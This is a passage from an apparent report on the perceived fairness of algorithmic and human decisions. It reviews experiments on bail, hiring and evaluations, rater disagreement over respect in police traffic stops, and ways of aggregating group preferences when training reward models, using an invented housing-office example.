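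In the second experiment, adding a hearing and interpretable reasoning almost exactly offset the penalty for using an algorithm. When neither was present, an algorithm scored 0.578 points lower than a human judge. Adding both raised the algorithm's score by 0.582 points (0.287 + 0.295), which put it 0.004 points above the human judge who offered neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting" and found no significant difference between the ratings of these two procedures.

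The match in size is a coincidence, because nothing in the design required it. It also compares a good machine procedure with a poor human one. By the same arithmetic, a human judge who offered both improvements would still be 0.578 points ahead of an algorithm that offered both. At the housing office, software running System B might seem about as fair as clerks running System A, but clerks running System B would seem fairer than either.

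Simple addition works only if a hearing raises ratings as much for an algorithm as for a human judge. Chen and colleagues detected no difference, but their estimates don't rule one out. In the second experiment, a hearing raised the human judge's rating by 0.355 and the algorithm's by 0.226, a difference of 0.129 with a margin of error of about 0.2 either way. A hearing could therefore help the algorithm's rating as much as the human's, or less than half as much. The difference was in the same direction in the first experiment, which had fewer people.

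The wording may also have inflated the value of a hearing. Participants in the no-hearing version read that hearings sometimes take place, that John would not get one, and what he could have done at one. The comparison was therefore with a withheld opportunity, as in the first experiment by Hildreth and colleagues.

### What explains the algorithm's lower ratings

Chen and colleagues also asked participants how often the decision-maker was right, whether it had considered all the relevant facts, whether it understood John's perspective, and whether John felt he had a good opportunity to make his arguments. They then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect a particular belief accounts for. If beliefs about accuracy explained the whole gap, people who thought the human and the algorithm were equally accurate would rate them as equally fair.

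| Belief | Share of the human–AI gap that it explains |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 29.3% |
| Thoroughness | 27.3% |
| Understanding of John's perspective | 12.0% |
| Voice | 2.0% |

Chen and colleagues infer that the gap has more to do with "hard" factors such as accuracy than with "soft", distinctively human ones. If so, algorithms that prove more accurate than judges might one day close or reverse the gap.

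The 2 per cent comes from an analysis of why people preferred the human judge, so it doesn't measure how much voice contributes to fairness. Half the participants in each group had read about a hearing, but the researchers did not run the same analysis on why people valued the hearing. People may have liked it because they thought it would help the judge get the answer right, or because they thought John deserved one.

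The shares for accuracy and thoroughness are also uncertain, because the researchers could randomly assign the decision-maker but not participants' beliefs. Participants rated fairness before they answered the questions about accuracy and the other qualities, so someone who already disliked the idea of a machine judge may have given it lower ratings on all the later questions. Chen and colleagues adjusted for people's general trust in legal authorities, but they acknowledge that the method depends on a strong assumption that nobody can verify.

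Participants thought the algorithm was less accurate, even though both versions of the story praised the decision-maker's competence. Telling people that a machine is accurate does not make them believe it, so it is harder to hold perceived accuracy constant just by describing decision-makers as equally accurate.

### Respect and individual consideration

In *What algorithmic evaluation fails to deliver*, Chun, De Cremer and colleagues (2024) put more weight on interpersonal treatment. They ran four studies with American participants and measured respectful treatment and freedom from bias on five-point scales, using items adapted from Colquitt's questionnaire.

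| What participants judged | Number | Respect: AI / human | Freedom from bias: AI / human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own recent job interview, with an AI or with a human on Zoom | 197 | 3.91 / 4.61 | 3.88 / 4.39 |
| The AI part or the human part of an interview that had both | 195 | 3.80 / 4.30 | 3.68 / 3.96 |
| An imagined performance report at an investment bank | 403 | 2.59 / 3.53 | 3.23 / 3.48 |
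| An imagined performance report at an insurance company | 198 | 3.04 / 3.49 | 3.27 / 3.51 |

Pooling the studies, Chun and colleagues estimated that evaluation by AI lowered perceived respect by 0.75 standard deviations and perceived freedom from bias by 0.35. An employer that removed all bias from its software might therefore still leave candidates feeling disrespected.

The interviews that combined AI and human evaluators provide the most useful comparison. In the first study, people interviewed by an AI may have applied for different jobs from those interviewed by a human, and the researchers could adjust only for differences they had measured, such as pay and interview length. In the second, every participant had met both kinds of evaluator while applying for the same job, and the researchers randomly chose which part each person would recall and describe. Differences in the job or the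 outcome of the application therefore could not easily explain why those who recalled the AI part felt less respected.

Chun and colleagues also argue that disrespect is the more basic reaction. The gap in respect remained when they held perceived bias constant, whereas the negative effect on perceived bias disappeared when they held respect constant. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because people who rated one highly tended to rate the other highly (correlations of 0.57 to 0.81). In the investment-bank study, the bias items were also much less reliable than the respect items (Cronbach's alpha of 0.68 against 0.96), and holding a noisy measure constant removes only part of the influence of what it measures. The difference in size between the two effects is stronger evidence.

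In the insurance study, participants also rated whether the evaluation took proper account of their individual characteristics. The AI scored 2.74 and the human 3.23, and this difference statistically accounted for about 0.32 of the 0.45-point gap in respect. The human evaluator was a senior vice-president, because the researchers worried that participants would otherwise imagine a supportive boss. The gap in respect was about half as wide as in the investment-bank study, where the evaluator was the employee's own manager. The two studies differed in other ways too, but some of what people miss when an algorithm evaluates them may be a relationship with the evaluator, which they never had with a benefits office either.

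A candidate may resent an evaluation that ignores her particular circumstances because it treats her as a data point, or because those circumstances would have raised her score. The questions do not separate these complaints, and none of the four studies told participants how accurate the evaluator was. The studies show that people experience algorithmic evaluation as disrespectful, but not how much they would mind it if they trusted its results.

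Other researchers have found similar reactions. *Rejected by an AI?* (2025) cites earlier studies in which job applicants perceived worse interpersonal treatment in AI screening and AI interviews. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026), 264 participants rated AI judges lower on procedural and interactional fairness. But in *Grading by AI makes me feel fairer?* (2024), college students rated AI graders as fairer than teachers, largely because they thought the AI was more transparent. Students who suspect a teacher of favouritism may also prefer to be treated as one case among thousands.

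### Job seekers choosing between hiring systems

A direct test of the instrumental account has to vary the procedure and the number of mistakes independently. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, did this with 1,919 job seekers in the United States. Each participant saw eight pairs of hiring systems and chose which system in each pair they would rather be evaluated by.

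The researchers described every system by six attributes and set each attribute at random:

- **Decision authority:** the AI decides alone, the AI screens applicants before a human decides, or the AI makes suggestions and a human decides.
- **Error rate:** the system wrongly rejects about 10, 20 or 30 per cent of qualified applicants.
- **Explanation:** the applicant gets a meaningful explanation or none.
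- **Opt-out:** the applicant can or cannot ask for a human evaluation from the start.
- **Appeal:** a human will or will not review a rejection.
- **Bias audit:** the system does or does not have an independent audit.

Researchers call this a conjoint experiment. Each attribute varies independently, so they can estimate its effect by comparing how often people chose systems with it and without it. People chose systems with an appeal 57.9 per cent of the time and systems without one 42.3 per cent of the time, a difference of 15.6 percentage points.

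The middle column below gives this effect for each feature. The right-hand column shows how much the effect changed as the error rate rose from 10 to 30 per cent, with a 90 per cent confidence interval.

| Feature | Effect on the probability of being chosen | Change as errors rise from 10% to 30% |
|---|---|---|
| A human is involved | 0.272 | −0.046 (−0.067 to −0.025) |
| Appeal | 0.156 | +0.001 (−0.020 to +0.022) |
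| Opt-out | 0.129 | +0.005 (−0.016 to +0.026) |
| Explanation | 0.128 | +0.010 (−0.011 to +0.030) |
| Bias audit | 0.068 | +0.012 (−0.009 to +0.032) |

The effect of human involvement combines the two arrangements in which a human decides. The effect was 0.287 when the AI made suggestions and 0.257 when it screened applicants first. Cutting the error rate from 30 to 10 per cent raised the probability by 0.285, about as much as involving a human. So on average, a system that left the decision to AI and wrongly rejected 10 per cent of qualified applicants was roughly as attractive as one that involved a human and wrongly rejected 30 per cent. The audit had the smallest effect, perhaps because it gives a rejected applicant nothing she can use herself.

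These effects alone do not show why people want an appeal, because even the best system in the experiment wrongly rejected one in ten qualified applicants, and an appeal could correct those mistakes. If applicants valued an appeal for correcting mistakes, its effect should have grown with the error rate, since it could help 10 of every 100 qualified applicants at the lowest rate and 30 at the highest. The right-hand column shows that the effect hardly changed.

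### Testing for the absence of a difference

A result that is not statistically significant may only mean that the study was too small to detect an effect. Wang and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test. Before examining the data, they decided that a change of less than 0.05 in either direction would be too small to matter. They then tested whether the data ruled out a rise of 0.05 or more, and whether they ruled out a fall of 0.05 or more. A feature passes if the data rule out both, which is the same as its whole 90 per cent interval lying between −0.05 and +0.05.

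Appeal, opt-out, explanation and audit all passed with the limit of 0.05, and appeal and opt-out would have passed even with 0.03. The choice of limit is a judgement, and 0.05 is generous for appeal because it would allow the effect to grow by about a third. But the interval for appeal extends only to 0.022, about a seventh of its effect.

By the same reasoning, the bail experiment established little about hearings. The 90 per cent interval for the difference between a hearing before an algorithm and one before a human runs from about −0.29 to +0.04 on the seven-point scale. To call the two equivalent, one would have to treat a difference of about 0.29 points as negligible, though that is most of the value of the hearing itself.

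Human involvement failed the test, but its advantage shrank at the highest error rate, whereas the error-correction explanation predicts that it would grow. The advantage was 0.285 at a 10 per cent error rate, 0.289 at 20 per cent and 0.239 at 30 per cent. Wang and colleagues do not conclude that people care less about having a human involved when a system makes more mistakes, partly because the result depends on the scale. The same influence changes a probability less when that probability is already close to 0 or 1, and people seldom chose the systems with the most errors. When they repeated the analysis using log-odds, which allow for this, the change was no longer statistically significant.

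Human involvement may also offer a second check, a person who takes responsibility, or a sense that somebody has bothered to look. In an unplanned comparison, applicants slightly preferred a human who received the AI's suggestions to one who saw only the applicants who had passed its screening. Only the first could accept someone the AI would have rejected, but this preference did not grow with the error rate either. Studies have reached conflicting findings on adding a human to an AI decision. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, found that even minimal human review removed the gap in perceived fairness, while Merz, Shollo and Hopf (2026), in *Procedural Justice and The Limits Of Explanations In Human-AI Decision-Making*, found that decisions made by a human and an AI together scored below those made by either alone.

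### Why the value of appeal might stay flat

A rough calculation shows that if applicants valued appeal only for correcting errors, its value should have risen much more with the error rate than it did. Each percentage point of error lowered the probability of choosing a system by about 0.014. Suppose that applicants expected an appeal to reverse half of all wrongful rejections. At a 10 per cent error rate, it would correct the wrongful rejection of 5 qualified applicants in 100, which should raise the probability of choosing the system by about 0.07. At 30 per cent, it would do so for 15, which should raise the probability by about 0.21. The value of appeal should then have risen by 0.14 between the two error rates, more than six times the upper end of the interval.

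Applicants valued an appeal at 0.150 even at the lowest error rate. By the same arithmetic, an appeal that reversed every wrongful rejection would have been worth about 0.14. Error correction alone could explain the choices if applicants thought appeals were almost perfect when the system rarely erred, but only about a third as effective when it erred often. This calculation is crude, and Wang and colleagues warn against treating differences between effects as exchange rates. The same warning applies to using these choices to set weights for a reward.

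But applicants' expectations could well have changed in this way. Wang and colleagues suggest that people may lose faith in appeals as errors mount. An employer who tolerates software that rejects three in ten qualified applicants may seem unlikely to run a careful review. They also suggest that people may take the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system works better than its stated error rate. Under either explanation, the value applicants place on an appeal could stay the same as errors rise, even though they care about results.

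The format may also have encouraged simple choices. At the reported hourly rate, the average payment corresponds to about five minutes for the whole survey. In that time participants compared eight pairs of systems, rated the acceptability of all sixteen and answered a few other questions. Someone in a hurry might count the rows marked "Available" and subtract something for a high error rate. They would then give an appeal the same credit at every error rate, even if they had no view about its intrinsic value. Although 92 per cent of participants correctly recalled that the error rate had varied, noticing this is easier than working out how it should affect the value of an appeal.

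If none of these explanations is right, several motives remain possible. Wang and colleagues point out that concern for standing, concern for dignity and distrust of unaccountable systems would all produce the same flat line. A follow-up experiment could at least isolate error correction by telling some applicants that reviewers reverse one wrongful rejection in ten, and others that they reverse nine in ten. If applicants found the second appeal barely more attractive than the first, it would be hard to maintain that people want appeals only to correct mistakes.

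Earlier research is mixed on whether people value fair procedure for its own sake. Wang and colleagues cite a finding that people are much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts, even when the permitted adjustment is too small to improve the forecasts much. They also cite a study in which people valued the interpretability of AI decisions at every level of accuracy, but valued it less as accuracy rose. We would expect that decline if people valued interpretability partly as a safeguard against mistakes.

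### How far the findings conflict

The bail experiment and the studies of respect seem to disagree about why people prefer human decision-makers, in large part because they label similar beliefs differently. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia count thoroughness, the belief that the judge considered all the relevant facts, as a "hard" factor. Chun and colleagues treat the belief that an evaluation takes account of someone's individual characteristics as a sign of respect. A participant who thinks an algorithm overlooks the details of a case could give it a low mark on both. Her answers would support an explanation based on the quality of decisions in the first study and one based on dignity in the second.

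The findings conflict more sharply over what better algorithms would achieve. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia expect people to view AI judges more favourably as the systems prove accurate. But the job seekers, who were shown each system's error rate, still strongly preferred human involvement when the rate was only 10 per cent. Greater accuracy could compensate for the absence of a human, but the preference for one was no weaker in the more accurate systems. Job seekers may have doubted the stated rates, as participants in the bail experiment seem to have doubted the algorithm's competence. Accuracy also left most of the gap unexplained in the mediation analysis, so both sets of results can be right.

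These results count against the argument that outcomes are enough, at least as a guide to what people want. A hiring firm that halved its wrongful rejections and abolished appeals could not assume that applicants wouldn't miss the appeals. The narrower claim that people value procedure for its own sake is supported but not proven. The best evidence for it is the flat value of appeal, but that evidence depends on what applicants believed about appeals, which nobody asked them.

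### What imagined decisions leave out

Participants who judged John Smith's case were observers, so they had to guess how a fictional defendant felt when they answered the question about voice. Chun and colleagues provide some evidence that this may matter less than one might fear. In their investment-bank study, half the participants imagined receiving the report themselves and half imagined that an employee named Jason had received it. The AI lowered perceived respect by 0.98 points in the first group and 0.92 in the second. However, no one in either group had actually lost a bonus.

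The job seekers answered for themselves, and three-quarters said that an AI had evaluated them before, but nobody rejected them in the experiment. They also didn't have to spend the time and effort that a real appeal takes, or risk losing it. Someone who likes the idea of an appeal may therefore never file one. An appeal may also matter a great deal after a rejection to people who paid no attention to it when choosing an employer.

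Opinions about a system may also be a poor guide to behaviour. Wang and colleagues asked participants whether employers have the right to use AI to make hiring decisions and whether they would apply to employers who do. Answers averaged 2.85 out of 5 on the first question and 3.24 on the second. About 8 per cent doubted the legitimacy of AI hiring but intended to apply anyway. An employer who took a steady flow of applications as approval would mistake these people for supporters.

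Average ratings can also hide disagreement. In *Public Perceptions of Judges’ Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making* (2025), participants rated judges who relied on their own expertise as fairer than judges who used AI, but Black participants gave higher ratings for procedural justice than White and Hispanic participants. All the experiments by Chen, Chun, Wang and their colleagues used American participants, whose expectations of a court or an employer may differ from those of people elsewhere.

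The bail experiment also dates from 2021, and in its machine hearing people spoke to a computer that transcribed their words. The earlier ratings don't show whether a system that asks follow-up questions and restates the claimant's account would seem more like a real hearing or more like an imitation of one.

Job seekers can usually apply somewhere else, and the experiment always offered them a second system. A claimant has only one housing office, and Wang and colleagues leave open whether their results would hold for people who cannot apply elsewhere.

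## Collecting ratings of respect from people who disagree

The housing office needs people to rate how System B treats its claimants. It has to choose whom to ask, what to tell them about each case, and whether they should score exchanges, compare them or explain their judgements in writing. These choices can change the ratings even when the exchanges stay the same.

### The person treated or someone watching

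*Procedural Justice in Police Action* (Worden and McLean, 2017) compared civilians' and trained observers' assessments of 411 police encounters in Schenectady, New York. The civilians first answered a survey about their encounters, and the observers later used a fixed protocol to code the officers' conduct from in-car recordings. A companion chapter, *Citizens' Subjective Experience and Police Action* (2017), reports that the civilians judged the officers' fairness rather generously compared with the observers' more concrete accounts. The officers' fairness, as coded by the observers, had very little effect on the civilians' satisfaction. Being searched sharply lowered the civilians' opinions, though much less if they had consented.

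Claimants and observers can disagree without either group being wrong. A claimant who expected to be ignored may be grateful for a two-minute call and not notice that the official never asked for her side. An observer with a checklist will notice, but he can't tell how the call felt to her. The office should use claimants' ratings to learn whether they felt respected, and trained observers' ratings to learn whether officials kept to a standard that claimants may not know about. If it trains a model on observers' ratings, it should not present the model's scores as a measure of how claimants felt.

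Observers also differ among themselves. In *Legal Affiliates’ Views on Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Kleanthous and Kasinidou (2025) gave 150 law students and young lawyers scenarios that they had earlier given to computer science students and graduates. In one, an airline's software chooses which passenger to move off an overbooked flight. The two groups saw the fairness of such systems differently. The legal group mostly held the company that owned or used an unfair system accountable, whereas most software developers in earlier research had named their own teams. The surveys were several years apart, so changing attitudes to AI may explain some of the difference.

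### Before or after the result

In the experiment that Rasel and colleagues describe, winning raised fairness ratings. Knowing the result may also affect how observers rate the treatment, even though they have nothing to win. In the Everyday Respect Project's *Studying Officer-Driver Interactions Using Bodyworn Camera Footage & AI* (2025), raters watched videos of traffic stops in Los Angeles and gave officers lower marks for respect when the stop involved a search. Officers may have treated those drivers worse, or the search may have made the same behavior look harsher.

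Researchers could separate these explanations by showing some raters the full video and others a version that ends before the search. The housing office could likewise survey claimants after they make their statements and again after the decision. It would need both surveys because some of the treatment, such as the reasons given for a refusal, comes with the decision.

Other background information can also change ratings. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people to imagine software that detects cancer in patients of two races and to rate the fairness of three versions. Two were equally accurate for both races, and the third was more accurate for one. Participants preferred equal accuracy when they had no information about separate models for each race, or read that those models were equally accurate. When they read that the separate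 models differed in accuracy, they tended to rate the version that kept that difference as fairer. The study concerns results rather than manners, but a rater could easily change her view of a curt official in the same way if she learned that the claimant had just threatened him.

### Scores or comparisons

Raters interpret the numbers on a scale differently. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) compares two ways of collecting expert judgements of aesthetic quality, scoring each item and choosing between two items. It reports that individual raters' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale. One rater gave a 1 or a 5 to 10 per cent of items, and another did so for 81 per cent. Raters agreed more closely when they chose between two items. The correlation between an individual's ranking and the group's ranged from 0.777 to 0.923 with comparisons and from 0.714 to 0.870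 with scores.

Comparisons, however, only rank the options. If two refusal letters are both insulting, a rater can pick the less insulting one, but her choice won't show that neither is acceptable. A reward model fitted to such choices with the Bradley–Terry formula can't show this either.

Comparing responses can also amplify small and often unimportant differences in tone or style, as *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found for automated judging. Raters should give tone some weight because it is part of respect. But a warm opening line could easily decide a comparison between two letters when it matters more that only one mentions an appeal.

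Raters may score a response differently when they see it beside another. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), raters scored responses from 1 to 7, sometimes one at a time and sometimes in pairs. When the researchers converted both sets of scores into rankings, the rankings differed in 58 per cent of 500 comparisons. The researchers suggest that people attend to different qualities when they see two responses together.

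*Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) notes that ratings can be cheaper and easier to provide than comparisons but are inefficient for distinguishing items of similar quality. The housing office could score all its letters to find any below an acceptable standard, then use comparisons only to choose among the best.

### What written reasons add

Two raters may both give an exchange a 3, one because the official interrupted and the other because the official never mentioned an appeal. The office could not tell from the scores alone which problem to fix. In *The Subjectivity of Respect in Police Traffic Stops*, Golazizian, Rahmati and colleagues (2026) therefore asked raters in the Los Angeles project for a written reason with every score.

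They also checked whether the reasons matched the scores. They deleted any mention of the rating itself, such as "respectful" or "a 4", and had five language models guess the score from the remaining text. The models guessed correctly about 60 per cent of the time, and their wrong guesses were usually only one point out. This suggests that the reasons reflect much, but not all, of the judgement behind the scores.

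Writing a reason might also change the score, for example by making a rater look for specific incidents instead of going by her general impression. The Los Angeles data cannot show whether this happened, because every rater wrote reasons. To find out, a study would have to randomly assign some raters to give scores without reasons.

### Rating respect in Los Angeles

Golazizian and colleagues started from 1,008 stops that the Los Angeles Police Department recorded on body-worn cameras between September 2021 and September 2022, about half of which involved a search. Before collecting ratings, they ran focus groups and interviews, surveyed more than 2,000 residents, read police training manuals and rode along with officers. They found that people often had conflicting preferences about the same behaviour, and that experience of the justice system strongly shaped their views. So the researchers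 recruited raters with different kinds of experience.

| Raters | People | Ratings | Average score for officers | Average score for drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police-affiliated | 5 | 300 | 3.69 | 3.97 |
| Previously arrested or jailed | 2 | 190 | 4.07 | 4.03 |
| Neither | 20 | 872 | 3.61 | 3.65 |

One to four people rated each video in this part of the project. They scored the officer's respect for the driver, and the driver's for the officer, from 1 ("very disrespectful") to 5 ("very respectful"). All the raters were observers, although those who had been arrested may have found it easier to imagine the driver's position.

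The researchers also wrote a rubric, a list of criteria for analysing the written reasons. They based it on the fieldwork, the training materials and research on procedural justice. The version for officers has four parts:

- **Emotions** include warmth, empathy and apologies, as well as insults and needless escalation.
- **Professionalism** includes greeting the driver, giving a name or department, and staying calm.
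- **Communication** includes asking for the driver's account, explaining the stop, checking that the driver understands, and not interrupting.
- **Context** covers things that may excuse an officer's manner, such as threats or loud bystanders.

The third part covers voice and informational fairness. One example is an officer telling a driver that he can contest the ticket in court. This part records whether the officer asked for the driver's account, but not whether the account made any difference.

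The project also asked raters about specific events, which leave less room for interpretation. Raters recorded a verbal attack or insult by an officer in only 26 of 895 stops. A measure of respect based on insults alone would therefore give nearly every officer a perfect score.

### Which raters gave higher scores

To find out which characteristics of the raters mattered, Golazizian and colleagues used a mixed-effects model. In outline, it splits each score into five parts:

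score = baseline + rater's background + details of the stop + rater's own habit + noise

The rater's background includes her group, age, gender and race. The details of the stop include the apparent characteristics of the driver and the officer. The rater's own habit is her tendency to score high or low that her background doesn't explain.

Group membership was the only rater characteristic that significantly predicted scores. Its coefficient was 0.541 for officers and 0.501 for drivers, about half a point on the scale. Age, gender and race had no significant effects, but with only 27 raters, the study could easily have missed moderate ones.

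Raters who had been arrested or jailed and raters affiliated with the police both scored officers higher than other raters did, by 0.553 and 0.526 points respectively. Police-affiliated raters also scored drivers 0.837 points higher. Golazizian and colleagues point out that this contradicts the assumption that people judge the other side harshly. One possible explanation is that people who have been through tense encounters with the police find an ordinary traffic stop polite by comparison.

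However, only two of the raters had previously been arrested. If people in such a group typically differ from its average by half a point, the average of two randomly chosen members would typically miss the group's true average by about 0.35 points (0.5/√2), and the average of 20 members by about 0.11. Two lenient people could account for much of the difference. The result for police-affiliated raters depends heavily on statistical adjustment, because their unadjusted average rating of officers was only 0.08 points above that of raters with neither background.

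In the model, officers also scored 0.344 points lower on respect when the driver had a foreign accent. The ratings alone cannot show whether officers were ruder to these drivers or raters interpreted the same conversation differently.

### Predicting how a particular person would rate

Golazizian and colleagues trained a language model to predict both the score and the reason that a particular rater would give, whereas most research tools would reduce these ratings to one score per stop. The prompt includes the rater's group, age, race and gender, along with a transcript of the stop, so the same transcript can produce different scores for different raters. In tests before any training, the model did better with the full description, even though the raters' age, race and gender did not significantly predict their scores.

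Training had two stages. In the first, called supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce the scores and reasons that real raters had written. In the second, it learned from pairs of reasons, one preferred and one rejected. The researchers built these pairs as follows:

1. A second language model acted as a judge. It read each reason and marked which elements of the rubric the reason mentioned.
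2. The preferred reasons were those that raters had actually written, plus paraphrases with the same meaning.
3. The candidates for rejection came from language models. The researchers rejected one if it mentioned too few of the rater's points, added too many of its own, or credited someone with warmth or empathy that the rater had not mentioned.
4. They paired preferred and rejected reasons for the same rater and stop, which gave 10,612 pairs, and trained the model to favour the preferred one.

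They measured the match between two reasons with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the model's points that the rater also made, and recall is the share of the rater's points that the model made. Suppose a rater mentions a greeting, an explanation, an interruption and a raised voice, while the model mentions the greeting, the explanation and the officer's warmth. In a simplified calculation, precision is 2/3, recall is 2/4 and F1 is about 0.57. Precision and recall both meet the researchers' minimum of 0.5, but the researchers would still reject the model's reason because it invented the officer's warmth.

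The second stage raised the F1 score for reasons about officers from 65.3 to 67.4 per cent, and for reasons about drivers from 68.1 to 69.9 per cent. The table gives the results for officers by group. The error is the average distance between predicted and actual scores after the first stage.

| Raters | Standard deviation of their scores | Error in predicted score | F1 after first stage | F1 after second stage |
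|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police-affiliated | 1.00 | 0.74 | 60.0% | 60.8% |
| Neither | 0.78 | 0.57 | 64.0% | 66.4% |
| Previously arrested or jailed | 0.63 | 0.35 | 78.0% | 80.4% |

The model predicted the scores of the two previously arrested raters best, but those scores also varied least, which made them the easiest to predict. The researchers kept about a tenth of the stops for testing, which would leave roughly 19 ratings from these two people. The gains are small for samples of this size. The second stage also increased the error in the predicted scores for officers from 0.57 to 0.637 for raters with neither background.

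The model also had less information than the raters, who watched the video. It read only a transcript, which omits tone of voice, facial expressions and posture. A sarcastic "sir" looks the same as a sincere one in a transcript. The rubric's example of warmth is an officer who smiled and used a polite tone, and a transcript would show neither. Some of the warmth the model wrongly added may therefore have been a guess about something it could not observe.

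Golazizian and colleagues acknowledge that describing the rater by group may also encourage people to treat coarse labels as fixed identities. They intend the groups as rough indicators of experience and stress that members of the same group differ. But only two raters had previously been arrested, so the model cannot learn much about how people with that history differ.

### Combining scores from groups that disagree

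In LAist's *A USC program uses AI to analyze LAPD traffic stops*, Benjamin Graham, who helps manage the project, said that police departments could use the tool to identify respectful officers for promotion or training posts. If former officers and other residents would rank the candidates differently, a department would have to decide whose predicted scores to act on or how to combine them.

The following example is invented. Two groups of the same size score three versions of a letter refusing housing benefit.

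| Letter | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief and plain | 5.0 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Long and apologetic | 2.0 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| A mixture | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

Averaging selects the mixture, although neither group rates it highest. If the office must send everyone the same letter, the mixture is a sensible compromise because each of the other letters offends one group. If it can send different letters, choosing the mixture needlessly gives up 1.2 points of respect in each group. An average of 3.8 would also look the same if everyone agreed that the letter was fairly good.

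Averaging is simple and uses every rating, but the result depends on whom the office recruits. If Group 1 had 80 raters and Group 2 had 20, the brief letter would win with an average of 4.4, although Group 2 finds it disrespectful. In Los Angeles, 64 per cent of the ratings came from people with neither background. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) makes the same objection to training on pooled preferences. If 60 per cent of raters like direct answers and 40 per cent like careful qualifications, the model will learn to be direct. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier work showing that majority voting can under-represent social groups in training data.

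Some disagreement is error. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined a dataset of online posts in which three people judged whether each post was hateful or offensive. When they split two to one, the third person might have had a different standard or misread the post, and three judgements are too few to tell which. The Los Angeles videos, with at most four raters each, have the same problem. Asking the same people to rate some videos twice would help, because a rater who repeats an unusual score probably means it, while inconsistent scores are probably noise.

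Keeping separate scores for each group shows where they disagree. The office could see that the brief letter scores 5 with one group and 2 with the other, and could offer claimants a choice. Developers can also train separate reward models. *PAFO* (2026) does this by training a model on everyone's preferences, which mostly teaches it the majority's, and then training it further on the minority's.

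This works best when the groups are distinct and large. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) simulated 60 raters and assigned them to three equal groups, which preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. Real people seldom divide so neatly. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) points out that group membership can be unclear, narrow groups leave too little data, and broad ones hide differences within them. The office would also have to decide which group each claimant belonged to. A claimant who learned she had received the letter for people with a criminal record might reasonably find that more disrespectful than anything in the wording. If everyone must get the same letter, separate scores do not determine which one to send.

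A third rule chooses the option whose lowest group score is highest. It would select the mixture regardless of group size, so a majority could not outvote a minority that felt insulted. The rule suits respect better than it suits many other preferences, because one group's delight with a letter does little to make up for another's humiliation.

But the rule can make one group much worse off to help another only slightly. Suppose a fourth letter scored 5.0 with Group 1 and 3.7 with Group 2. The rule would still choose the mixture, so Group 1 would lose 1.2 points and Group 2 would gain only 0.1. *APPA* (2026) aims to reduce this problem by adjusting each group's weight according to how well the model has served it so far. It improved results for the worst-served group by up to 28 per cent compared with averaging, but the tests used multiple-choice questions, which are much simpler to score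 than a conversation.

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, found that a common version of the minimum rule also performs poorly when the worst-served group, which the rule is meant to protect, is a small minority. Their alternative learns what the groups' judgements have in common, so a small group can benefit from everyone's data.

The rule also depends on a 3 from one group meaning the same as a 3 from another. If one group generally scores more harshly, its scores will usually decide the result. The office could correct for this by measuring each score against the rater's own average, but that would also erase any real difference in how much respect people expect. In Los Angeles, the lowest average scores for officers came from raters with neither background, who were also by far the largest group, so a minimum rule there would tend to follow the majority.

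## Scoring respect and explanations with language models

Anyone who wants to measure respect routinely has to automate the rating, because people can't rate enough cases. The 27 raters in Los Angeles reviewed about a thousand traffic stops, while American police make about 26 million vehicle stops a year. A busy housing office also sends more letters than any panel could read.

### Counting respectful phrases in Oakland

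In *Language from police body camera footage shows racial disparities in officer respect*, Voigt, Camp and colleagues (2017) showed that this was possible. The transcripts they used covered 981 stops by police in Oakland, California, in April 2014 and contained 36,738 usable utterances by 245 officers.

They first had 70 people rate how respectful, polite, friendly, formal and impartial the officer was in 414 of the utterances. The raters saw the officer's words and the driver's preceding remark, but not the driver's race. The five ratings overlapped so much that two underlying scores, which the researchers called Respect and Formality, accounted for 93 per cent of the variation.

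The researchers then wrote software to count features that linguists associate with politeness. Apologies, thanks, reassurance ("no problem") and concern for the driver's safety raised the Respect score, while informal titles ("my man") and stumbling over words lowered it. The score is a weighted sum of the logarithms of these counts, so a second apology adds less than the first. The researchers estimated the weights with a regression on the human ratings.

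The model's typical error was 0.840, against 0.842 for an average rater compared with the others. This is a modest improvement on guessing the average score every time, which would give an error of about 1 on the same scale, and the features explained only about a quarter of the variation in the ratings. The average rater did no better because one person's rating of one remark is very noisy. The model is a poor guide to a single utterance but useful across thousands, where random errors largely cancel out.

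Officers spoke less respectfully to black drivers than to white drivers, even after the researchers adjusted for the driver's age and gender, the officer's race, whether there was a search, and the result of the stop. The average gap was small, at 0.05 on a standardised scale, but it was clearer at the extremes. White drivers were 57 per cent more likely than black drivers to hear an utterance from the most respectful tenth, and black drivers were 61 per cent more likely to hear one from the least respectful tenth. The gap was already present in the first 5 per cent of the stop, before most drivers had said much.

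Averaging would not remove a systematic error, such as software giving lower scores to a casual style that officers use more with one group. That explanation is less likely because the human raters, who did not know the drivers' race, found the same gap in the smaller sample, and officers were equally formal with both groups.

Voigt and colleagues released their trained models, and others have since extended the approach. *Towards AI-Driven Policing* (Srbinovska, Srbinovska and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 study that used language software to evaluate a training programme and found that officers behaved more professionally in traffic stops afterwards. The paper's own system, built for 1,225 videos from Rochester, New York, separates the speakers, transcribes their speech automatically and uses a language model to pick out signs of respect and de-escalation. The Los Angeles project replaced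 word counts with its rubric.

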